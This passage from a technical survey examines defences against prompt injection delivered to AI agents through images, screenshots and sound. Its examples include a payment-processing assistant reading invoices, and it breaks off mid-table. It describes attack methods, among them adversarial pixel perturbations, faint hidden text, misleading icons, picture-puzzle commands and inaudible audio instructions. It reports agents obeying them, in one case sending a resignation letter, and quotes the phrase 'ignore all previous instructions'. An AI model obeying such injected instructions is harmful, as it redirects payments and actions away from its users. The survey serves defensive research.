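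These figures also overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker computed the images without accounting for any transformation. An attacker who expects one can include it in the calculation. If the transformation is random, the attacker averages the loss over many transformed copies to find a perturbation that works on most of them, a method known as expectation over transformation. Agents routinely resize screenshots to fit the model, so Aichberger and colleagues included an approximation of that step in their calculation, and their patches worked despite the resizing.

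Random noise did better in Malik and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Without a defence, strong attacks reduced its scores for captioning images and answering questions about them to almost zero. Adding noise to each image raised the scores to about the level of specially hardened models, even when the attacker had averaged over noisy copies. It lowered scores on clean images only slightly. Noise also raised the similarity between the encoder's outputs for perturbed and clean images from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, so it undid part of the perturbation's effect before the language model received the image. The protection did not hold against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, and Malik and colleagues recommend it only where attackers lack that knowledge.

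Han and colleagues also tried a defence that does not alter the image. Their attack makes the model output the label of the attacker's listing, so they gave every listing a new random six-character label at each step. On one set of shopping tasks, attack success fell from 93.8 to 11.7 per cent. But the models could hardly use the random labels, and completed only 15.9 per cent of legitimate tasks.

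### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it little by little. Purification uses the same ability to clean an image that may have been tampered with. The best-known version is DiffPure, which the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. It begins by mixing the image with random noise z:

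x′ = √a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · z

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The diffusion model then removes the noise in small steps, producing an image like those it was trained on. The added noise masks the perturbation but leaves the larger shapes recognizable, so the model can use them to reconstruct the image.

Reducing a removes stronger perturbations but also destroys more of the picture, and the diffusion model has to generate whatever is missing. For an invoice this could be worse than blurring, because the model could replace an unclear 3 with a sharp 8. If the digit were only blurred, the assistant or a clerk might notice and ask for a better photograph.

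Attackers have broken this defence on image classifiers. According to the survey, they calculate how each pixel affects the final result through the entire chain of denoising steps, working in segments to save memory. This lets them find a perturbation that survives purification.

There is less evidence on vision-language models. *CoDefend* (2025) fine-tunes a diffusion model to purify images, guided by a written instruction to remove adversarial noise and keep the original details. It also places a protective text before the user's prompt. Its experiments on captioning and question answering use attacks aimed at the vision-language models, not at the purifier. The survey found no published adaptive attack that breaks CoDefend and presents this as a gap in the research. Given what happened to DiffPure, it would be unwise to treat this gap as evidence of robustness.

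### Hardening the vision encoder

Instead of cleaning each image, developers can train the encoder to ignore perturbations. This is called adversarial fine-tuning. For each training image, the developer computes a damaging perturbation, just as an attacker would, and then adjusts the encoder so that the perturbation has less effect. One common objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖F_θ(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖² ]

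F₀ is a frozen copy of the original encoder, and F_θ is the encoder being trained. The inner maximization finds the perturbation that moves F_θ's output furthest from F₀'s output for the clean image, and the outer minimization adjusts the parameters θ to reduce that distance. Because the new encoder's output stays close to the original's, developers can swap the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

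Wang and colleagues use this distance as one of two training signals. The other pulls the encoding of a perturbed image towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. They report that their encoder resists perturbations better in classification, captioning and question answering than one trained with FARE, a widely used method that relies on the distance alone. In one example, they asked LLaVA which ride was in the middle of a perturbed picture, and it answered "None" with the original encoder, "Bus" with the FARE encoder and, correctly, "Ferris wheel" with theirs.

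Staying close to the original encoder also limits how much resistance the training can add. Malik and colleagues therefore built LLaVA models around encoders trained with perturbations throughout, on very large collections of images and captions, and trained the rest of the model to fit. Of their tests, TextVQA, which asks questions about text in photographs, is the closest to the accounts assistant's work. CLIP is the ordinary encoder, and the two AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained with perturbations at scale.

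| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean images | Attack at 4/255 | Strongest attack, at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.9% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 31.0% | 15.5% | 5.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 39.0% | 29.5% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 42.3% | 32.1% | 17.8% |

The attacker in these tests had full access to the hardened model, so the figures reflect an attack designed against the defence. FARE lost more than a quarter of its accuracy on clean text. The largest encoder lost almost none, but it still lost more than half of its correct answers under a strong attack.

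An attack that makes a model give a specific wrong answer can do more harm than one that causes random errors. If the accounts assistant misreads a number at random, the bank will probably reject the payment, but if it reads the number the attacker chose, the money is lost. Malik and colleagues tested these targeted attacks separately, on 25 images with three target captions each. The attacks almost always succeeded against CLIP and mostly succeeded against FARE at 8/255, but largely failed against the encoders trained at scale.

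Hardening the wrong part of the model can make it worse. When Malik and colleagues trained the language model and projector on perturbed images but kept the ordinary CLIP encoder, average question-answering accuracy on clean images fell from 54.5 to 36.5 per cent, and accuracy under the strongest attack was still zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised accuracy under attack from 25.9 to 30.2 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean images by 2.5 points. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) likewise found that CLIP resisted attacks best when only its vision encoder was fine-tuned, and that changing its text encoder as well gave much worse results.

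The main doubt about these encoders is whether they can withstand perturbations as large as those used against agents. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests its hardened encoder in LLaVA at 2/255, and Malik and colleagues go up to 8/255, but the attacks on agents used 16/255 and 32/255. Han and colleagues found that lowering the limit from 16/255 to 8/255 cut their attack's success on shopping tasks from 93.8 to 73.2 per cent. However, a real attacker does not have to keep to the lower limit, and a slightly grainy photograph of an invoice would hardly raise suspicion.

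### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is the only one of the four defences that has a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation can change the model's answer for a single image, but it can only slightly shift the proportions of answers across the noisy copies. If the most common answer leads by a wide enough margin, no small perturbation can change it.

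Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter turned this idea into a formula in 2019. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most common answer has a probability of at least pA, and every other answer has a probability of at most pB. The answer then stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The formula measures size by the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

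With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Changing each of them by 16/255 gives an L2 norm of √150,528 × 16/255, or about 24, which is 76 times the certified radius. Changing every value by a single level (1/255) gives a norm of 1.5, which is also outside the guarantee. If the attacker changes values by 16 levels each, the certificate covers changes to at most 26 values, the equivalent of fewer than nine pixels.

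More noise extends the radius but makes the image harder to read. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of about 64 on the 0–255 pixel scale, which is probably enough to obscure small print.

Smoothing was designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of answers, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) address this by using a second language model to sort the answers, either into harmful and harmless or into groups with the same meaning, and then counting the votes for each group. In the harmful/harmless case, the certificate remains valid as long as the sorting model is right more than half the time. An agent's actions need less sorting, since "pay this account" and "ask a clerk" are already distinct options. When no answer wins a majority, the procedure gives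 no certificate, and the assistant could pass the invoice to a person.

Seferis and colleagues tested whether LLaVA 1.6 would keep refusing harmful requests accompanied by an image, using σ = 0.5. With 1,000 noisy copies, certification took about 38 seconds on four A100 processors. With 100 copies, it took 2.8 seconds, but the certified radius was only around 60 per cent of that obtained with 1,000. More copies help only up to a point. Even if 10,000 copies all gave the same answer, the certified radius at their settings would be about 1.6, a fifteenth of the size of the 16/255 attack.

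*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger radii for a safety filter that judges images and text together. Its method covers an attacker who changes the image and also adds words to the text. The average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could add one word-piece and 3.99 when only the image could change. These averages come from 100 examples chosen because at least one of the methods could certify them.

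Most of that radius comes from a very low threshold. The filter raises an alarm if it classifies more than 0.0046 per cent of the noisy copies as unsafe, or about one in 22,000. An attacker has to make the filter classify nearly all of them as safe, which is difficult. With σ = 1, a filter that flags only half of the copies would already have a certified radius of 3.9. However, misclassifying very few copies of a harmless image can also trigger a false alarm. Such a low threshold cannot be used to read an account number, because the system needs one correct answer and not just a reason for suspicion. Each example took about 500 seconds on an H100 processor, or 156 seconds for the image alone.

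An adaptive attack on 20 examples from Delattre and colleagues failed to break the certificates. The theorem behind the certificates rules out a successful attack within the certified radius, so the test mainly shows that the software implements the theorem correctly. An attacker's best option is to make a change larger than that radius.

### A clearly printed instruction

Suppose the attacker instead prints, in ordinary type at the bottom of the invoice, an instruction to pay a different account. Purification would leave the instruction intact, because the diffusion model has learned what real photographs look like, and sharp black letters on white paper are a normal part of them. If the noise damaged a letter, the reconstruction might even repair it. Mild compression and blur also leave normal print readable, as they must for the assistant to read the invoice.

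A hardened encoder fails for a different reason. It is trained to treat the altered image x + δ like the original x, but here the original is itself malicious. The encoder is meant to convey the sentence accurately, and a better one will do so more reliably.

Smoothing could certify the attack, because the certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. If 990 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image lead the assistant to pay the attacker, the procedure returns that payment as the winning answer and certifies that no perturbation within a certain radius can change it.

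These defences can still help when an attacker combines perturbations with text in an image. Balakrishnan and Mendapara's perturbations made degraded text legible to the model again, and a filter that removed them might leave the text too faint for the model to follow. But an attacker who can print the text clearly does not need a perturbation, and stopping that attack depends on recognising the instruction in the text.

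## Detecting malicious instructions in images, screens and sound

In a visual prompt injection, such as an instruction written on an invoice, the model usually reads the attacker's words correctly, as a person would. Defences against perturbations try to make the model see what a person sees, so they don't address whether it should follow the instruction.

Whether an instruction is malicious depends on the agent's task as well as the words. On a genuine invoice, "Please pay the account below within 30 days" is the part an accounts assistant most needs. In a product review, the same sentence would be an attack on a shopping agent.

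An image can also redirect an agent without any legible instruction. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Chameleon, an attack that changes the pixels of an uploaded picture by up to 32/255 so that an agent opens the attacker's web address. Defences against perturbations work on this attack, whereas legible instructions call for a detector. Random noise of up to 8/255 cut Chameleon's success on one social media site from 60.8 to 11.8 per cent for an agent built on LLaVA, although the attack was not adapted to the noise.

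### Reading the text or the whole screenshot

The simplest detector extracts the text and classifies it. Software can take the text of a web page from its code, but a photograph or screenshot needs optical character recognition (OCR). *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested five text classifiers on attacks against web agents. One, known-answer detection, prompts a language model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has presumably followed an instruction in the text. Another, PromptArmor, uses GPT-4o to check whether the text contains a malicious instruction.

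A detector can also classify the screenshot directly. In its plainest form, a model such as GPT-4o looks at the picture and answers yes or no. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, avoid the large model and combine two cheaper signals. One is a measure of how varied the edges in the image are:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

Here ∇x is the change in brightness at a pixel and E is the average over all pixels, so φ is the variance of edge strength. A busy page has a high φ. Du and colleagues observe that attacked pages tend to be smoother, and SnapGuard raises an alarm when φ is below 4,450. In their examples, φ was about 17,000 for two harmless images, and 457 and 2,672 for two attacked ones.

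For the other signal, SnapGuard runs OCR on the screenshot and on a copy with near-white areas inverted, which brings out pale text. It then searches the combined text for fixed patterns, such as requests to click, enter credentials or override earlier instructions. The whole check takes 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 seconds for GPT-4o.

The table shows the share of attacks that each of three detectors found. The SnapGuard figures come from Du and colleagues, who based their test set on WAInjectBench. The other figures come from Liu and colleagues.

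| Content | PromptArmor (text) | GPT-4o (screenshot) | SnapGuard (screenshot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts with an instruction | 60.7% | 92.9% | 71% |
| Pop-ups with an instruction | 0.9% | 75.5% | 70% |
| Faint form fields with an explicit instruction | 91.9% | 77.6% | 80% |
| Form fields without an explicit instruction | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Pixel changes across the page (WebInject) | not tested | 0% | 53% |
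| Harmless content flagged | 0.1% | 0.3% | 14% |

The other text in the pop-ups hides the instruction from the text classifiers, but the box is obvious in a picture. The text classifiers also rely heavily on explicit commands to detect attacks. When Liu and colleagues rewrote forum posts by hand to remove the explicit instruction but keep the intent, PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70 to 36 per cent.

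SnapGuard found about half of the WebInject attacks, which GPT-4o missed completely, because its smoothness check does not rely on words. But the check measures how a page looks rather than the instructions on it. It also raises false alarms on plain, harmless pages, and attackers in the adaptive tests described earlier could choose a different background.

### Asking a model to reason about the image

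*MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) uses a general model to examine an image and explain its verdict. The prompt gives the model the role of a security researcher and four worked examples, two harmless and two hostile. The model labels the image "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", summarises the intent behind it and lists any attack techniques. The software treats "suspicious" as malicious. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method detected 98.9 per cent of 2,000 attacked images from WAInjectBench and raised no false alarms on 1,072 harmless ones.

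The second result means little for an agent that browses the web, because 1,000 of the harmless images came from a collection of yoga photographs. Most of the WAInjectBench attack images are screenshots, so a detector that flagged every web page and passed every photograph would have scored well. In the text part of the test, the same model flagged 30 of the 120 harmless examples, which included emails, comments and web text.

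For WebInject, Li and Li wrote a longer prompt that instructs the model to inspect the texture of the image, read the text, and then check whether the two fit together. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 99.8 per cent of 500 attacked screenshots with this prompt, but only 66.2 per cent with the ordinary one. The prompt also includes the rule that real websites tend to use flat, clean colours and that texture usually indicates an attack. The harmless images came from the same collection as before, so the test does not show how often this rule would lead the model to wrongly flag a shop page full of compressed photographs.

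Li and Li also report that SnapGuard flagged every harmless image. However, they tested their own version, which measured smoothness differently, so the result is weak evidence about the original.

### Training on matched pages

Chen and colleagues used the attacked pages in their benchmark, together with their clean twins, to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a pair of small detectors with 0.8 billion parameters each. One reads text, as HTML, Markdown or an accessibility tree, and the other reads full-page screenshots. For an attacked page x⁺ and its clean twin x⁻, training minimises

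L = ½ · [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

The detector gives each page x a score f(x), and a higher score means a more suspicious page. BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, applied here to each page separately. The last term compares the twins' scores. Softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large, so this term is small only when the attacked page scores higher than its twin by clearly more than the margin m. The constant λ sets the weight of this term.

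Suppose m is 1, and a page with a large "Sign in now" banner scores 2.0 with an injection and 1.8 without one. The detector has mostly reacted to the banner, and the comparison term is about 1.17. If the scores were 2.0 and −2.0, the term would be about 0.05. Because the banner is on both versions of the page, the detector can widen the gap only by responding to the injection.

On screenshots, BrowseSafe-Guard reached an F1 score of 93.32 out of 100 and flagged 6.08 per cent of clean pages. F1 combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. The best general model in that test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 78.70, but Chen and colleagues tested only four models on screenshots, all fairly small. The text detector did best on HTML, with an F1 score of 98.29, and flagged 1.35 per cent of clean pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the frontier models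 cost between $19 and $181.

These scores come from testing the detectors on pages from the same collection they were trained on. About 96 per cent of the injections there are explicit, so the scores mainly measure how well the detectors recognise openly worded commands.

### Comparing two views of a page

An agent that receives both a screenshot and the DOM can check one against the other. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a verifier, a separate vision-language model that receives the DOM, the original instruction and the coordinates of the proposed click. The verifier raises an alarm if, for example, the click would land on a transparent layer over a button, or inside a frame that the DOM labels as an advertisement. In another version, a model from a different vendor compares the screenshot with the first model's answer, because an image computed to deceive one model is less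 likely to deceive both.

This method works for attacks that appear in only one view, such as the hidden text on the fake documentation sites that asked agents to buy a licence key, but it cannot expose an instruction that is the same in both views. An attacker who controls an HTML5 advertisement can also rewrite the DOM to evade the check on frames. Fake cookie notices have defeated view comparison as well.

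Harmless pages often differ between views as well. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many live sites have gaps in their accessibility trees because the developers did not do the extra work. A detector that treated every mismatch as an attack would flag many of these sites. A photographed invoice has no DOM, so the accounts assistant could compare views of the bank's portal but not of the invoice.

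Chen and colleagues cannot test this method with their benchmark because they kept only injections that appeared in every view, but they show that running the same detector on several views finds more attacks. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, detected 73.7 per cent of attacks in its best text view, and 87.7 per cent when an alarm in any of three text views counted as a detection. Each extra view also gives the detector another chance to raise a false alarm.

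### What the error rates mean in use

BrowseSafe-Guard's results on screenshots look good until one accounts for how rare attacks are. The test used equal numbers of attacked and clean pages. In that case, if r is the recall, meaning the share of attacks found, and f is the false-positive rate, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

With F1 = 0.9332 and f = 0.0608, r is about 0.928. Now suppose that one page in 1,000 carries an injection. For every 1,000 pages, the detector will produce on average:

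- True alarms: 1 × 0.928 ≈ 0.93
- False alarms: 999 × 0.0608 ≈ 60.7

That is about 65 false alarms for each true one, so a flagged page has only a 1.5 per cent chance of being hostile. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1 per cent. If one page in 100 carried an injection, there would still be six or seven false alarms for each true one.

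Perplexity's data suggest that this problem is real. The classifier in its browser agent flagged about 603,000 of the pages that Chen and colleagues considered for their benchmark. The models that voted on the candidates found a working injection on only 58,036 of 1,092,957 pages. Even if the classifier flagged all of those pages, only about one in ten of its flags was correct by the voters' standard.

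False alarms also add up over a page and over a task. Liu and colleagues' combined text classifier wrongly flagged 2.48 per cent of harmless comments and issue reports. A page contained 6.7 of these on average, so the classifier would flag about 15.5 per cent of harmless pages if its errors were independent. Under the same assumption, an agent that reads 20 harmless pages with BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot detector has a 71 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. An agent that stopped at every alarm would rarely finish a long task.

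These rates are acceptable if an alarm restricts the agent instead of stopping it. After an alarm, the agent could keep reading but would need a person's approval to pay, send a message or download a file. If one page in 20 leads to such an action, the roughly 62 alarms per 1,000 pages would produce about three approval requests. The accounts assistant could still pay a flagged invoice if it names the supplier's stored account, and pass it to a clerk if the account is new.

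A slower, more accurate model could also recheck the flagged pages. Rechecking only those pages would limit the extra computation, but any false alarms that both models raise would remain.

A page should not get extra privileges just because the detector raised no alarm. The detector misses about 7 per cent of attacks even when nobody has adapted them to evade it, so a payment to a new account needs the same approval whether or not the detector flagged the invoice.

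### Ordinary instructions and fine print

Web pages are full of legitimate instructions in buttons, forms and help text. Some pages even contain the wording of an attack. Li and Li give the example of lecture slides on AI security that quote "ignore all previous instructions". A keyword filter would flag these slides, but a reasoning model could recognise them as teaching material. Li and Li do not report a separate test of such cases. Paired training addresses false alarms more directly, because the ordinary instructions appear in both examples in each pair.

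Even a detector that handled all of these correctly could not tell from an invoice alone whether a notice of changed bank details is true.

With fine print, the detector first has to find the text. SnapGuard's inverted copy of the screenshot helps it find pale text on a white background. In one example, OCR on a screenshot of a government form found only ordinary form text, but OCR on the inverted copy also found fragments of an instruction to override the user's task. Without the inverted copy, SnapGuard's average detection rate fell from 66 to 57 per cent.

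The detector also has to inspect the same image the agent receives. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues mention attacks in which an instruction becomes visible only after software shrinks the image. If the detector checks the full-size image but the agent receives a smaller copy, the detector may miss the instruction.

Fine print can also be readable and contain no command. "Your free trial renews at €90 a month" is a statement, so a detector that looks for instructions would not normally flag it, but the user is harmed when the agent clicks "accept" on their behalf.

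### Pictures without words, and speech

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* demonstrates instructions made entirely of pictures. In a harmless example, a model interpreted pictures of a printer, a person waving and a globe as "print hello world" and wrote the program. Other picture sequences led to commands that read or deleted a file. OCR finds no text in such images, so a detector that relies on OCR output has nothing to classify.

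A model that reasons about the whole image might solve the same puzzle and recognise the command. But NVIDIA presents demonstrations without success rates, and the detector tests above did not include picture puzzles. NVIDIA recommends checking the model's output instead, and asking for explicit confirmation before sensitive actions. Checking the output has the advantage that a command to delete a file looks the same there whether it came from words or pictures.

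With sound, the detector also has to work out who is speaking. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) examines instructions that a third party inserts into the background sound around an agent. It tests 11 agents in a closed environment, using a benchmark of eight scenarios and ten attack patterns. When the injected speech overlapped with other sound, Gemini 3 Pro Preview followed the instructions in 69.1 per cent of cases on average.

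A plain transcript does not record who is speaking, so a text classifier checking it cannot distinguish a legitimate "Pay the invoice today" from the finance manager from an attack using the same words in a video playing nearby. *Piggybacking on Perception* proposes a defence called Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification, which, as its name suggests, separates the sounds before checking them.

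In some audio attacks, listeners cannot hear the instructions. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) uses perturbations, which are computed changes to sound or music that a listener would not notice. A transcript from an unrelated speech recogniser would probably contain nothing suspicious. The defences the paper examines include a prompt that shows the model one harmless exchange and one hijacked exchange before the real request.

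### Misleading interfaces that contain no instruction

An attacker can also mislead an agent by adding an ordinary icon to the screen. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) started from 885 screenshots on which two specialised models had clicked the right place. A language model used each screenshot and its task to propose which icons to add and where. Software then searched a large collection of icons from real phone, web and desktop interfaces and chose icons similar to the proposed ones. The rules excluded icons that covered too much of the correct target or looked too much like it.

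The search ran for up to five rounds, with three proposals in each, and kept the most promising icons after each round. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the correct target on 22.2 per cent of the screens it had originally got right, compared with about 3.2 per cent when the icons and positions were random. It clicked one of the planted icons on 15.3 per cent of the screens. GUI-Owl-7B, a smaller model specialised in operating interfaces, missed on more than half. Icons chosen to mislead one model worked almost as well on others.

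This attacker has unusual advantages because the search uses the exact task and the position of the correct target. The experiment also measured single clicks, and many wrong clicks would do no harm. Still, Yang and colleagues designed the attack to pass safety filters by using icons that are harmless interface elements in themselves. An icon becomes harmful because of its position relative to the user's intended target, which a detector that looks for instructions does not examine.

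Deceptive buttons pose a more basic problem because a hostile button can look identical to a genuine one. If one "Sign in" button leads to the real site and an exact copy leads to the attacker's, the two screenshots are the same image x, so any detector that sees only the screenshot must give both the same score f(x). A detector that flags every hostile copy therefore flags every genuine button too. Paired training cannot help, because the two scores cancel and the comparison term stays at Softplus(m) whatever the detector learns.

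The innocent-looking pop-ups that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used come close to this situation, because only the button's hidden destination is malicious. Three detectors from WAInjectBench flagged none of the original pages. By contrast, older pop-ups stated the malicious task openly, and several defences cut their success to nearly zero. The retrained version of WARD caught all the new pop-ups but also flagged many harmless ones.

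A useful check on such a button requires information from outside the image, such as the address the button opens or whether clicking it serves the user's task.

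## Training the model to ignore instructions in its data

Models often follow an injection that they would flag as an attack if asked, as the BrowseSafe++ experiments showed. Much of the necessary knowledge is therefore already in the model, and developers train the model to use it. The aim is for the model to treat the user's words as commands and everything else it perceives, such as a web page, an invoice or a background voice, as information.

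Let u be the user's request, d the content the agent reads, and s an instruction that an attacker adds to that content. A well-trained model π should choose each action a with about the same probability whether or not s is present:

π(a | u, d + s) ≈ π(a | u, d)

The model must still respond to facts in d. If the amount on an invoice is €1,480 instead of €1,840, the payment should change too, but it should not change because somebody adds "pay this account first". The formula is less helpful for a sentence like "our bank details have changed", which belongs to d if the supplier wrote it and to s if an attacker wrote the same words.

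Users can also authorize the model to follow instructions in its data. If a manager tells the accounts assistant to "sort out whatever the supplier asks for", the supplier's email becomes something close to a list of commands. AutoDojo's attacks succeeded much more often after requests like this. More training may not help much, because the model has to guess how much the manager meant to allow.

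### Instruction hierarchies

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text by authority. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published a version in 2024 that ranks the developer's standing instructions first, the user's messages second, and tool results such as web pages last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. They trained the model to respond to a tool result containing an injection with the answer it would have given without the injection, which is the condition in the formula above.

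For the accounts assistant, the rank of text in a photograph depends on how the photograph arrives. If the assistant fetches a photographed invoice from a mailbox, the software can label it as a tool result. If a clerk uploads the photograph in a chat, it arrives inside the user's message and may share the rank of the clerk's own words. A developer could train the model to give text in pictures a lower rank regardless of who uploads them, but then the assistant might ignore a photographed to-do list that the clerk wants it to follow.

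Recent scores suggest that the lowest rank is the hardest to enforce. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 per cent against direct injections, which come in the user's message, and 97.13 per cent against indirect ones, which come in documents or web pages. The second figure comes from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's system card, and Cross doesn't say how many attempts were made. If each attempt independently had a 2.87 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts.

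### Preference training

Preference training shows the model a good and a bad response to the same input and teaches it to favour the good one. Sizhe Chen and colleagues used this method in 2025 for Meta SecAlign, a pair of open models. Each training input x contains a user's request and some data with an injected instruction. The good response y⁺ answers the user, and the bad response y⁻ obeys the injection. Training minimises

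L = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets how strongly changes in probability affect the loss. The two models start out identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the good response ten times as likely and the bad one a thousand times less likely lowers the loss to about 0.34. Ordinary fine-tuning would only raise the probability of the good response.

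Meta SecAlign also gives untrusted data its own role in the input, separate from the user's message. Training examples place the injection randomly at the beginning or end of the data, so the model cannot learn simply to ignore the last sentence. The original model writes the training responses, which limits unwanted changes to its style.

The loss depends only on the injections in the training set, however, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search almost always found others that worked.

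### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can respond by searching for new injections during training. In principle, they want the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over s of loss(θ; u, d, s) ]

where the loss is high when the agent follows s. The objective has the same form as the one for hardening a vision encoder. There, the attacker had to stay within a small limit ε and could follow gradients, but an injection can be any text at all. In practice, another language model does the searching, and the worst injection it finds stands in for the true maximum.

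The attacking model needs a reward for success, which is hard to define because attackers can have almost any goal. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that no single grader covers every goal, and that a goal can be as harmless as making the model reply in another language. Its method generates the rewards automatically, with a separate test of success for each goal.

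A year later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described such an attacker for the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection and rerun the simulation several times before committing to a final version. Reinforcement learning rewards it for attacks that work. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harmful tasks can take tens or hundreds of steps, and the attacker finds out only at the end whether it has succeeded.

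In one case, the attacker wrote an email containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on attacks like this one, prioritizing those that currently succeed. By December 2025, it had released one such version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and other safeguards.

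Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's private reasoning. This may help the company find attacks first, but it does not ensure that the attacker finds the ones a criminal would use.

OpenAI later trained an attacker called GPT-Red alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid failure it caused. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the defenders earned rewards for resisting attacks and for finishing their tasks. Without the reward for finishing tasks, a defender could do well by refusing to read any document.

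InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers. It got an agent running a vending machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order. After training with GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, the comparison model named by The Hacker News (2026).

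### Results on a shared set of attacks

AI companies publish system cards, which report safety tests, when they release new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and reuses 1,130 attacks from a competition in which contestants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking data or making unintended payments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, uses a larger version with 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios. In both tests, the Claude models ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

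| Model and date of card | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The last column is calculated from the first, using the formula for independent attempts. Rounding cannot explain the whole difference for Opus 5 in July, because even a rate of 0.15 per cent would give 2.2 per cent after 15 attempts. More likely, the successes cluster in a few scenarios and the model resists nearly every attack in the others. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so attackers could not learn from failures during the 15 attempts.

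Opus 5's rates roughly doubled between two tests just over five weeks apart, although the model was the same. The later test used new scenarios and attacks, and it included Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous content, which can pass a cybersecurity request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Either change could have raised the rates, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

GPT-5.6 Sol did little better in this test than its predecessor, with an attack success rate of 20.0 per cent after 15 attempts, compared with 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5. The sixfold improvement on OpenAI's direct injections evidently did not extend to these indirect ones. Other companies' models may have had extra safeguards in this test, because Gray Swan accessed them through their public services.

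### Results for computer and browser use

Anthropic tested its models on computer use against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The browser test had ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, using attacks that professional testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models wrote out their reasoning before acting, which Anthropic calls "thinking".

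| Model | Computer use, no probes | Computer use, with probes | Browser, no probes | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |
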